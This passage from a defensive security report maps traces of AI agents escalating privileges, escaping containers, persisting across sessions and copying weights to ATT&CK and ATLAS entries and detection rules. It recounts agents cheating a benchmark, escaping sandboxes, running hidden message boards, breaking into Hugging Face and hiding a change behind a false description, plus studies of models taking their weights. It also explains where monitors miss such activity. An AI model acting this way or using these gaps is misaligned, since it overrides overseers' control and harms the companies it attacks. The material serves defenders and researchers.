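MITRE ATT&CK separates misuse of a system's own mechanisms for granting extra rights (T1548) from exploitation of software flaws (T1068). The mechanism coding agents encounter most often is probably sudo, a tool on Linux and macOS that lets approved users run a program with another account's rights, usually root's. ATT&CK lists abuse of sudo and its settings as T1548.003.

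When an agent uses sudo, the log shows a process running as root with the agent among its ancestors. Installing a package on Linux usually leaves the same record because it needs root, but it need not give the agent any lasting rights. A change to sudo's settings is more worrying because it can add the agent to the list of approved users. The agent could then act as root at any time, which few tasks require.

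On macOS and Windows, a program can ask the user to approve extra rights. According to ATT&CK, one macOS function for this does not check whether the program comes from a reputable source or whether someone has tampered with it. A record that the user typed a password therefore shows that they agreed, but not that they knew what would run. In cloud systems, administrators often allow accounts to request higher access for a short time. This is safer than granting it permanently, but ATT&CK also lists abuse of this arrangement (T1548.005), so a defender should record each request and the reason for it.

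A software flaw can give an agent rights that nobody approved. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, connects T1068 with flaws in code rather than configuration mistakes. The exploit may leave no log entry, but the log can show a process running as root with no use of sudo or other approved step to account for it. Authorised security testing leaves the same trace, and gaps in the logging can too, but little other engineering work does. The trace is therefore a stronger warning sign than most of the actions in this group.

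Most of these checks depend on the log's record of which process started which. That record can be wrong, and programs on Windows can falsify it (ATT&CK T1134.004).

Little public data exists on AI-assisted privilege escalation. It made up 2.4% of the observed actions in the sample that Guru and colleagues analysed, and container escapes were notably rare, but those figures are for human attackers.

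Besides root, MITRE ATLAS counts accounts with permission to perform a specific function as higher access. For an agent at a software company, the right to approve code changes may be more useful than root in a temporary container. That right would be recorded in the code-hosting service's log, so a monitor that covers only the machine would miss it.

### Leaving a container

Many operators run agents in containers. An agent that escaped its container would reach the host machine and might then reach the other containers running on it, according to *Escape to Host* in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences. ATT&CK lists this technique as T1611. It would help an agent escape containment, and might also hide the agent's activity if the logs cover only the inside of the container. The *Loss of Control Threat Matrix* reports that agents have completed the first steps of an escape, citing evidence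 from 2024 and 2025.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) looks for containers running in privileged mode, which removes much of their isolation from the host. It also looks for unusual mounts, which make parts of the host's disk visible inside the container, and for container-management commands that reach the host. Processes that then start on the host, outside the container, are further evidence of an escape. Docker, a widely used container program, records when someone creates or starts a privileged container.

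The operator may have chosen a container's privileged mode and mounts before the agent began work. If the host's whole disk is mounted, the agent can read the host's files without escaping the container, and the log will show only ordinary reads. A defender should check these settings before relying on the container as a sandbox. MITRE ATT&CK's *Escape to Host* recommends not running containers as root by default and removing mounts they do not need.

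Developers also have good reasons to use these settings. They routinely mount a project folder so that an agent's edits appear on their own machine, and some tools for building containers or monitoring servers need privileged mode. Mounting the host's entire disk is much less common, and if the agent itself requested it during a task unrelated to containers, someone should find out why.

### Scheduled jobs, startup files and services

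Windows records a new scheduled task as event 4698, one of the log sources in MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Job Creation*. On Linux, MITRE ATT&CK's cron rule combines file changes and process starts, both from the audit log.

Cron also starts harmless software. An older Elastic rule, *Potential Persistence via Cron Job*, excludes root's jobs and makes exceptions for Docker, a backup program and a mail program. Elastic still gave its alerts a low risk score of 21 out of 100.

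Version 16.1 of ATT&CK, as listed by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, has separate numbers for startup entries. T1037 covers scripts that run at boot or login, and T1547 covers other ways of starting a program automatically at those times. T1543 covers services, which are background programs that the operating system manages. The system may restart a service that stops, so the program may start again if a defender ends its process without removing the service.

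Installing a database or web server normally adds a service, and The Hacker News reports that coding agents also wrote to the Windows startup folder during ordinary work. Detection.FYI's *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* lists builds, package installations and approved scripts as harmless causes of alerts. A service is easy to explain if it came with a package the user asked for, but harder to explain if it runs a script from the agent's temporary folder or starts the agent program itself.

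A case from July 2026 shows why a defender should read these records together. Elastic investigated a developer's Mac where Claude Code was in use. One search began with the reputation of a web domain that a program descended from the agent had contacted, and another began with alerts from the machine, including one from a rule called "Persistence via GenAI Tool". Much of the earlier activity was noise or concerned tunnelling and VPN software. By combining the searches, Elastic reconstructed a single sequence that included sending credentials out and adding a LaunchAgent, a file that makes macOS start a program when the user logs in. Without the other records, the LaunchAgent could have looked like part of a routine software installation.

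Finding such a change in system logs is difficult even for language models. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on Linux and Windows logs. Each recording for the persistence task contained one act of persistence among 495 to 1,538 log lines covering five to ten minutes. The models had to name the ATT&CK technique and give the time. Several models were good at spotting data theft, but on the other tasks the models often mistook harmless activity for an attack. Odd file names and large bursts of activity seemed to mislead them, and coding agents produce plenty of both.

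### Login keys and plug-ins

SSH is the standard way to log in to a Linux machine from another computer. Each account can have a file of permitted keys, and anyone who holds a matching key can log in as that account. MITRE ATT&CK lists changes to this file as sub-technique T1098.004, under *Account Manipulation*. An added key usually still works after the password changes, so resetting a compromised account's password may not remove the intruder's access. The trace is a change to one small file, followed by a login if someone uses the key.

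Elastic's *SSH Authorized Keys File Modification* raises an alert when an SSH authorized keys file changes, but makes exceptions for several programs that can change it for innocent reasons. These include a text editor, a file-copying tool, and Puppet and Chef, which companies use to set up many machines in the same way. The exceptions were easier to justify when only people and management software were likely to use these programs. A coding agent may use them too, so a rule for agents also needs to take account of which process started the program.

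A user may well ask an agent to set up a server so that a colleague can log in. The defender can then check that the login key came from the colleague, as the request implies, and that the agent didn't generate it during the session and keep the private half.

Plug-ins add code to a program that people already use, and the code runs whenever that program does. No new job or service appears, and the process log may show only the program's name. ATT&CK uses T1137 for code that starts with office programs and T1505.003 for web shells, which are scripts on a web server that let an outsider run commands. OpenAI's agents created plug-ins and accounts during the Hugging Face intrusion.

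Installing a plug-in usually leaves a new file in the application's plug-in folder, and sometimes the application also starts a process that it does not normally start. Developers often install extensions for their code editors, so the new file is hard to interpret without knowing what the extension does and who asked for it. The Elastic rule on Detection.FYI advises investigators to look for recently installed extensions when an alert comes from a code editor such as Cursor.

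### Persistence when an agent's session ends

A program that keeps running keeps what it has in memory. A language model's weights don't change while it works, so it carries nothing from one session to the next unless the software around it supplies the material. An agent's actions in one session can therefore affect a later one only through something outside the model, such as a notes file, a configuration file or a job that starts a new copy.

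Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions when they start, and can often write to it. An agent might use the file as intended, to record how to run a project's tests, but it might also tell future sessions to use a certain credential or skip a certain check. In both cases, the system log would show only a changed text file, with no new process, account or job. To tell the two apart, a defender has to read the text and keep earlier versions to see which session added each line.

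Configuration files can also change what an agent can do, for example by connecting it to new tools or widening its permissions. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* raises an alert when a program changes an AI tool's configuration for the first time in a set period. Elastic classes this as persistence and links it to ATLAS technique AML.T0081. It advises investigators to check the changed file for suspicious tool servers, unauthorised plug-ins and unusual permissions, and to check whether the AI tool then connected to unknown domains. New but legitimate settings also trigger the rule. The rule is better at catching an unfamiliar program than the agent itself, which may update its own settings regularly.

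Attackers already use these files. *Your AI agent's config is now the payload*, from the security company Tenable, describes worms that poison the configuration of coding assistants and spread across an organisation's code repositories through the developers' own tools. A poisoned file can travel with the project, so deleting the agent's account or rebuilding its machine might not remove it. If an agent behaves oddly after reading such a file, the instruction may have come from an outsider, a colleague or one of the agent's own earlier sessions, and the file's history is the best place to find out which.

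An agent might also schedule a new copy of itself, which products such as Cline already offer as a feature. The copy usually needs no weights on the machine because it is the same agent program, calling the developer's model over the network with a credential. The trace is an agent process whose parent is the scheduler instead of a user's terminal, followed by requests made with a particular credential. Revoking that credential stops every copy that depends on it, which is far easier than recovering stolen weights. The *Loss of Control Threat Matrix* advises against long-term credentials that an agent could use to start further agents.

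Agents can also start copies during a session. The matrix calls this subagent deployment and rates current ability as partial, because agents can launch simple setups but researchers have not yet shown complex, unauthorised ones working without failure. It recommends limiting the rate of requests, restricting communication between agents and watching for suspicious new agents. Coding agents routinely hand parts of a task to subagents, so a new subagent deserves attention mainly if it outlives the session or has access the original agent lacked.

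The public catalogues cover these arrangements unevenly. ATT&CK covers scheduled jobs regardless of which program they start, so it includes jobs that start an agent. ATLAS has entries for changing an agent's configuration and for planting text in its memory, but these would apply only by analogy to an agent that left instructions for its own later sessions. The matrix's persistence techniques include dormant backup copies that start when the main copies go down. This technique is the author's proposal, and there is no evidence for it yet.

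### Actions, traces and innocent causes

ATT&CK describes what each action does for a human intruder, so treating it as a threat from an AI agent often involves an inference. The table marks inferences with an asterisk, including innocent causes based on general engineering practice rather than a published rule. The numbers T1037, T1068, T1137, T1543 and T1547 follow version 16.1 of ATT&CK. MITRE sometimes retires or replaces entries, so a team writing rules should check these numbers against version 20.

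| Action | Threat it would serve | Catalogue entry | Log source | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches files for credentials | Access beyond the task | T1552.001 | File access, process starts, later logins | Code analysis; security scanning |
| Logs in with a credential it found | Access beyond the task* | T1078 | Login records, such as Windows event 4624 | Deployment through a service account* |
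| Creates an account | Access that survives revocation* | T1136 | Windows event 4720; cloud and online-service logs | Setting up a test or service account* |
| Adds a role or group to an account | Wider or longer-lasting rights* | T1098.003, T1098.007 | Records of role and group changes | Giving a new service the access it needs* |
| Uses sudo or changes its settings | Wider rights* | T1548.003 | Process starts; changes to the settings file* | Installing software (use of sudo only)* |
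| Exploits a software flaw | Rights that nobody approved* | T1068 | Root process with no approved step behind it* | Authorised security testing* |
| Leaves its container | Escape from containment | T1611 | Docker records; new processes on the host | Tools that build containers or monitor servers* |
| Schedules a job | Running after the task ends* | T1053, including T1053.003 for cron | Linux audit log; Windows event 4698 | Backup and mail programs |
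| Adds a startup entry or service | Running after a restart or shutdown* | T1037, T1543, T1547 | File changes; process starts at boot or login* | Package installation |
| Adds a login key | Access that survives a password change* | T1098.004 | Change to the file of permitted keys | Management software such as Puppet or Chef |
| Adds a plug-in | Running whenever the application does* | T1137 or T1505.003, depending on the application* | New file in the plug-in folder* | Installing an editor extension* |
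| Changes an agent's configuration | Influence over later sessions* | ATLAS AML.T0081 | File changes | New but legitimate settings |
| Schedules a new copy of itself | Running after the task ends* | T1053, for the job* | Job record; agent process started by the scheduler* | A product's own scheduling feature |

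## Which actions take a model or its data off the system?

Self-exfiltration requires a large file transfer and a second computer able to run the model. An agent can collect credentials, gain root privileges and schedule jobs without moving anything off the machine it runs on.

### From the weights file to a running copy

Published evaluations of self-replication cover roughly the same steps, which the table groups into five stages. The order can vary, since an agent might rent a server before it accesses the weights.

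| Stage | Observable action | Who would hold the record | ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | An unfamiliar account or process reads the weights files | The developer | No exfiltration yet |
| Moving them out | A large or long-lasting upload | The developer | T1041, T1048 or T1567 |
| Obtaining computers or money | A new cloud account or payment; unexplained load on other people's machines | Cloud companies, banks, the machines' owners | T1496, if the agent uses computers without permission |
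| Starting the model elsewhere | A new model-serving program and heavy processor use, often after a large download | The second computer's owner | T1496, if the agent uses computers without permission |
| Keeping it running | Startup entries, scheduled jobs or further copies | The second computer's owner | Persistence entries such as T1053 |

Most agents cannot reach their own weights. A coding agent on someone's laptop sends text to a model in a data centre and gets only the replies back. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model cannot normally duplicate itself like an ordinary file. It would need a tool, and an account with access to the storage that holds the weights. Agents that AI companies use for their own research are the most likely to have both.

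In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) recommends that developers log which account accessed the weights and when, even at the lowest of its five security levels. The software that serves the model to customers reads the weights whenever it starts, so a defender can treat reads by its account as normal and review reads by any other account. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee can access, so that any attempt to open the copy raises an alert. However, it notes that many experts think such decoys are ineffective.

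Running a copied model costs money, but not necessarily much. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting processors at $5 to $8 an hour for one mid-sized model and $1 to $2 for two smaller ones. The largest models would need far more hardware. An agent might charge the cost to its operator's cloud account, where it would appear on the bill. It might also use processors without permission, as the agent ROME did to mine cryptocurrency during its training. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* recommends that operators prevent agents from setting up servers without approval and require a human to approve any financial operation.

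The last stage can look like routine maintenance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent copies itself when an automated process keeps shutting down services to free up resources. In another test, agents must balance a changing workload, which engineers often do by starting more copies of a model. A defender can check whether the copies exceed the agent's quota and whether they run on machines the task covered.

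### How ATT&CK classifies outgoing data

ATT&CK classifies data theft partly by the connection that carries the data. T1041 covers data sent over the connection an intruder already uses to control a compromised machine. T1048 covers a separate connection that uses another protocol, and T1567 covers uploads to a legitimate web service such as cloud storage. If an agent copied weights straight to a rented server, that would probably fall under T1048, while uploading them to a file-sharing site would probably fall under T1567. T1496, Resource Hijacking, covers using someone else's computers, most often to mine cryptocurrency.

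T1041 does not fit agents well. An agent's program constantly exchanges data with the model that directs it, and when the agent reads a file, the contents usually go to the model's servers with the next request. Confidential data can therefore leave the machine during ordinary work, over a connection that the operator has approved. The operator can restrict and log which files the agent opens, but traffic on that connection is weak evidence of theft.

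MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2025) looks for programs that rarely use the network but send unusual amounts of data after reading files. Agents use the network constantly, so this rule is more useful for the programs an agent starts than for the agent itself. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) recommends software that blocks sensitive data in outgoing traffic, but only for unencrypted connections.

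Many of the thefts in that entry involve small amounts of data. The malware PowerShower, for example, collected recently changed documents smaller than 5 megabytes. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, which is 200,000 times that size.

### Why weights differ from a password

An agent can send out a password in a fraction of a second, and a limit on the volume of outgoing data would not stop it. But the owner can change the password, and anyone who uses it has to log in to the owner's system, which leaves a record. Model weights take much longer to transfer, but the developer cannot revoke them, and whoever runs them elsewhere never has to contact the developer. The transfer is therefore the developer's best and possibly last opportunity to stop the theft.

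The time it takes to transfer a model is its size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. Its size is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) multiplied by the bits used for each. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte (eight bits) each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

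| What leaves | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at 8 bits each (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same model at 4 bits each (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A tenth of the full size (100 gigabytes) | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| A 100-byte password | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a thousandth of a second |

The two middle rows reflect RAND's warnings against relying on a model's full size. Models still work reasonably well at 4 bits per parameter, so a thief might copy only a 4-bit version. Many large models also consist of parts called experts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026)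 estimates that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, reducing the time for a theft from months to days.

A longer transfer gives the defender more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, so the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. For illustration, if *p* were 5%, a nine-day transfer would go unnoticed about 63% of the time, and a hundred-day transfer less than 1% of the time. A real monitor's chance of detection would vary with how unusual the traffic looked, but the formula shows why a defender might slow all outgoing traffic rather than try to recognise the one bad transfer.

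### Limits on outgoing traffic

RAND proposes such limits at two of its security levels. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. One of its options lets researchers run any code they like on the weights, in an environment whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. It limits every connection out of the protected site to, for example, 5% a year, and enforces the limit in hardware so that an intruder who controls the software cannot lift it. At these rates, copying the full weights would take 100 years at Level 3 and 20 years at Level 4. Copying a tenth as much data, if that were all a thief needed, would take ten years at Level 3 and two years at Level 4.

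RAND's examples for level 3 differ in strictness. A server limited to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour can release about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a terabyte. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, more than the size of the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. An agent with several researchers' credentials could combine their quotas, so a monitor should also track the total across accounts.

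Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A rough calculation shows how they could restrict legitimate use. A yearly limit of five per cent of a terabyte allows 50 gigabytes, or about 137 megabytes a day. A token, the unit of text a model produces, takes up about four bytes, so the limit allows around 34 million tokens a day. A service with a million daily users could send each of them about 25 words. Compression and additional protected sites would raise that allowance, but a popular service would need a great deal of both.

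Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) is more optimistic about using such limits to protect a company's most powerful model. Greenblatt expects that this model will need to send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over its lifetime than its weights contain. A developer could reduce that total by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre and using a weaker model to help compress its answers. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the idea a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful extra defence. The main uncertainty is the ratio of output to model size, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the idea suits cheaper, heavily used models less well.

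At least one developer has started to use such limits. Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls but gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would have great difficulty stealing the weights before being caught. The work had already helped the company detect and respond to attacks, because it required finding out how data was leaving its systems.

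The same safeguards require any employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These rules would make it harder for an agent to reach the weights with one stolen credential. However, the standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. An agent doing research on those systems would have the same access, so the standard offers limited reassurance about the agents best placed to copy themselves.

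### What a traffic limit misses

A limit on outgoing traffic based on the size of the weights would not stop an agent from sending out a password, a customer list or a page of source code. Some of a developer's most valuable secrets are also small. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey an important discovery about how to build a model. RAND notes this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company cannot lock it in one place as it can the weights. Restricting which documents an agent may read is probably a better defence against such leaks than measuring its traffic.

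The limit would not stop an internal rogue deployment either, which Redwood Research considers potentially a bigger problem than exfiltration. Greenblatt also lists unmonitored use inside the data centre as a remaining concern. The records to check are those of processor time. If a training job has a budget of 100 processor-hours and some go to running a model instead, the network log may show nothing unusual.

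Developers legitimately copy full weights when they open a new data centre, so a transfer limit has to make an exception for approved copies, which leaves another gap. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such transfer and that the approval specify the number of copies. A monitor can then compare every large transfer with the list of approvals.

An agent may not need to upload anything if its weights are already public. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded, the agent found that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it directly to the second computer. The evidence would have been a large download on that computer, with no large upload for a monitor on the first computer to detect.

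### How far agents get in tests

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tested the skills needed for replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining weights, obtaining computers, installing a model on them and keeping it there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, where a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 1 in 15 would be enough for a 50% score. This scoring suits a test of ability, but the failed attempts would also leave traces that a defender could use.

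The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks included getting through the identity checks of financial services and buying computing time from a cloud company. Models did best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to install a model and keep access to the machine. The Institute cautioned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions then. RepliBench also never required an agent to complete all the stages in one run.

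Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a computer on an isolated network, copy a model's weights and supporting software to it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model directing the agent | Runs | Gained root on the target | Copied the weights | Got a working copy |
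|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Claude models could already break into the target in May 2025. Their later progress was in moving the weights and getting the model to run, the kind of work agents had struggled with on RepliBench. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to a 33% success rate with GPT-5.4. More capable models have appeared since, so these results are better treated as a minimum for current models.

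Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anyone can download their weights, and the researchers had put the files where the agent could access them. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because their own were on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach. The tests therefore measured the Claude and GPT models' skill at installing a model but not at stealing one.

Copies could also make further copies. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, in a chain across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it a single prompt and did not intervene until they ended the experiment after the third copy. The *Loss of Control Threat Matrix* is now out of date in listing such recursive replication as theoretical.

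The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had one deliberate security flaw and stored login details where a successful intruder could find them, and none had intrusion detection or other layers of defence. The researchers also gave the agent the target's name and made sure the machine had suitable processors. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with such processors is probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet.

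The runs produced large file transfers, unusual processor use, new model-serving programs and network scanning, all of which are visible to defenders. But most of these happen every day at companies that work with AI. The agents used various ordinary copying tools, so a rule based on a transfer's volume and destination should work better than one that looks for a particular program.

Speed is a harder problem, because each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. A traffic limit would help, since the larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes and would take more than 26 hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second. Some runs failed because transfers timed out, so a slower connection might have stopped others.

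Developers now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's original policy made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version, according to Air and colleagues, drops it from the thresholds for the level 3 safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model is released. These changes make outside tests like Palisade's more important.

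### Has a model taken its own weights outside a test?

As of May 2026, no public case showed a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control outside a test. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. Air and colleagues repeated that finding five months later and described no exception. They mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox, but it transferred no weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face, but this was theft from another company, not self-exfiltration.

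Models have tried to take their weights or replicate in staged situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it tried to take its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. The models in the 2025 study may only have been trying to complete the assigned task.

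The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because a developer might not notice a theft or might not disclose it. More recent evidence concerns rogue deployments inside a company, which would leave no outgoing transfer to find. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR did not present this as a finding that any agent had done so.

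## What did OpenAI's agents do in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, found credentials exposed on the internet, and used them to break into Hugging Face. Before and during the break-in, they created administrator accounts, installed plug-ins, gained root on machines they had no permission to control, and ran Hugging Face's servers remotely. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

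The agents left plenty of evidence. OpenAI's responders received one alert two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face and another six days before. They investigated and found part of what was happening after each alert, but let the tests continue.

### One server that every agent could reach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, and were mostly looking for a way to cheat on it. Each task gives an agent a program with a specific flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI switches off its usual safety filters for this test to measure the most a model can do. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

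Each agent had its own container, without direct access to the internet. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a JFrog server program that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many agents used the same Artifactory credential, so an entry under that account in the server's log would not by itself have shown which agent was responsible.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the intrusion a classic isolation failure, because OpenAI separated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access. OpenAI's account supports this, since that component, Artifactory, was the agents' main way out. But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and better isolation would have limited the damage from those flaws without removing them.

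### From a message board to administrator accounts

The first known case of an agent writing a file to Artifactory was on 20 April. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Others found such notes and began to write their own, using the server as a message board. Their shared credential allowed them to write files, so they broke no technical barrier, and a log would have shown a permitted account saving a small file.

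On 26 May, agents reached the internet by getting Artifactory to fetch outside material for them. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no response, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, that training of the highly persistent research model began on 11 June. The model therefore trained while the board was in use.

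At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, the agents used a flaw in Artifactory to give the shared credential administrator rights, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. That night they downloaded a plug-in to the server, and by 29 June they were running commands through it. OpenAI reports no alert for the new accounts or the plug-in, although these are among the easiest events to log on a package server.

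The first alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a program contacting many network ports to find out which services answer). Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. One likely reason is that people expect hacking during a hacking test, so the alert had an innocent explanation. That explanation fit the port sweep much better than the message board, which no ExploitGym task called for. By then the two administrator accounts already existed, and a list of recent changes to Artifactory's users would have shown them.

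Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the Artifactory server and made it unavailable, which led to an investigation after an alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas), plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings. They concluded that someone had administrator-level control of the server. The agents had held that control for almost nine days.

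OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. It also stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential. However, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### Back on the internet

The rebuilt server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July. They also started a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names.

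By 20 July, the part of Artifactory's storage that contained the new board held about 20 million files and folders, roughly 1.4 million for each day since the rebuild. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1.2 million of these were messages and files that agents had posted. Most of the rest seemed to come from other attempts to cheat, and less than 5% of it looked like ordinary use. Counting new folders per hour might have exposed the board quickly, without anyone reading a message.

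On 9 July, two agents separately gained root on the virtual machine that ran their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it reached the internet through Artifactory instead. A blocked connection is a weak warning sign by itself, because software installers often try outside addresses, but it is a strong one when it follows an unexplained gain of root on the machine running the sandbox. A monitor has to connect the two records to notice this.

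The agents also began to use other people's computers. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in, and an agent gained root inside its container. The agents used that container as their base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. In a public archive, agents found the credentials of a user at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used that account to store tools and stolen data.

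On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. It checked that they allowed changes to the accounts and posted them on the board, where agents in other tests could get them. OpenAI could have seen the post on its own server, but Hugging Face could only have seen unusual activity in its users' accounts.

### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses background programs called workers to process uploaded datasets. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a dataset made by an agent caused one of these workers to return its settings, including credentials. The first command did not run until 16:07, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

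That evening an agent installed a program for controlling workers remotely, which falls under ATT&CK's Command and Control tactic. Every five seconds, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new instructions, and it uploaded results to the same dataset. At that rate, each worker would have made about 17,000 checks a day. A rule that flags unfamiliar addresses would probably have missed this traffic because it went to Hugging Face's own website, but a monitor can detect traffic with such regular timing.

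The agents then moved from the workers to the machines that ran them. Hugging Face runs its containers on clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. The agents gained root on at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a cluster. They also started a privileged container with the host's disk mounted, which ATT&CK lists as a sign of container escape. They went from one worker to control over several clusters in less than 13 hours.

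Much of that speed came from an ordinary mistake at Hugging Face. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze, describes a single credential that several clusters shared. A configuration error had given it full administrator rights, so stealing it gave access to all of those clusters.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network (VPN), cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging system. They connected the Modal customer's container to the VPN and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also altered a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change its code, which set off the company's automated tests. Wijk and colleagues note that the agent gave the proposal a false, harmless-looking description. The proposal was closed without being adopted.

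Only 56 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions, or 0.3%, were data theft, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the security-testing company SecureLayer7. A monitor that watched only for stolen data would have had few actions to detect and would have raised an alert late.

Hatagale also points out that the agents persisted without a scheduled job, a service or a program saved on disk. Each time their temporary environment disappeared, they downloaded their tools again from public websites. A rule for cron jobs like the one in the invented log would have missed this, so a defender also needs to watch for repeated downloads of the same unfamiliar program.

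### How Hugging Face found out

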